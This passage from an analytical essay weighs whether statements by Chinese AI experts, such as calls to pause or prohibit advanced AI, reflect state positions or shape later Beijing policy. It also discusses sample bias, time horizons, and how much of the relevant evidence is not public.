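Guo's reply is also weak evidence against the view that these experts speak for the state. If Beijing had been using them to persuade Americans to slow down, September was its best opportunity, because leading figures in American AI were already asking for a slower pace. Beijing could have welcomed that part of the essay and attacked the chip controls separately. But the experts risked little by signing, because Beijing had taken no position on the statement. Signing after Guo had spoken would have taken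 more courage, so whether Yao and Zhang repeat the call now is a better test of their independence.

In an earlier case, too, government action did not match an expert's statement. MIRI notes that Zeng signed a March 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments. Chinese regulators did not pause anything and kept registering new AI products. By 2026, Zeng was asking for something stronger.

### Few cases, chosen afterwards

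Four or five cases are too few to estimate how often experts' statements match later government action. They are also a biased sample, because people remember a proposal when something similar happens later and forget the rest. A better test would take every proposal that a fixed group of experts published before a particular meeting and count how many the government adopted within a year. The articles from the week of the May 2026 summit would be a reasonable place to start.

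The result could also depend on how long the government is given to act. Mokry credits the scholar Wang Yiwei with helping to shape China's new global initiatives. Wang argued in 2016 that China should offer solutions to the world's problems, and Beijing began launching the initiatives in 2021. An idea may well take five years to get through a bureaucracy, but in that time other people will have suggested something similar. With a five-year limit, it is too early to call the superintelligence statement a failure, and almost any general warning could eventually count as a success.

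The three apparent matches also required little of Beijing. The framework is voluntary, CnAISDA started without a budget, and the incident channel has no announced start date. A prohibition on superintelligence would have required far more. Officials need less persuading to take undemanding steps, so the matches may be due more to how little the measures required than to the experts' influence.

Most of the relevant evidence is not public. A scholar could sign a public call for a prohibition but privately tell a ministry that it was impractical, or avoid the subject abroad but argue for strict limits in an internal report. Outsiders would misread the scholar's position in both cases. They also can't see which bad ideas experts talked officials out of, which may be some advisers' most useful work.
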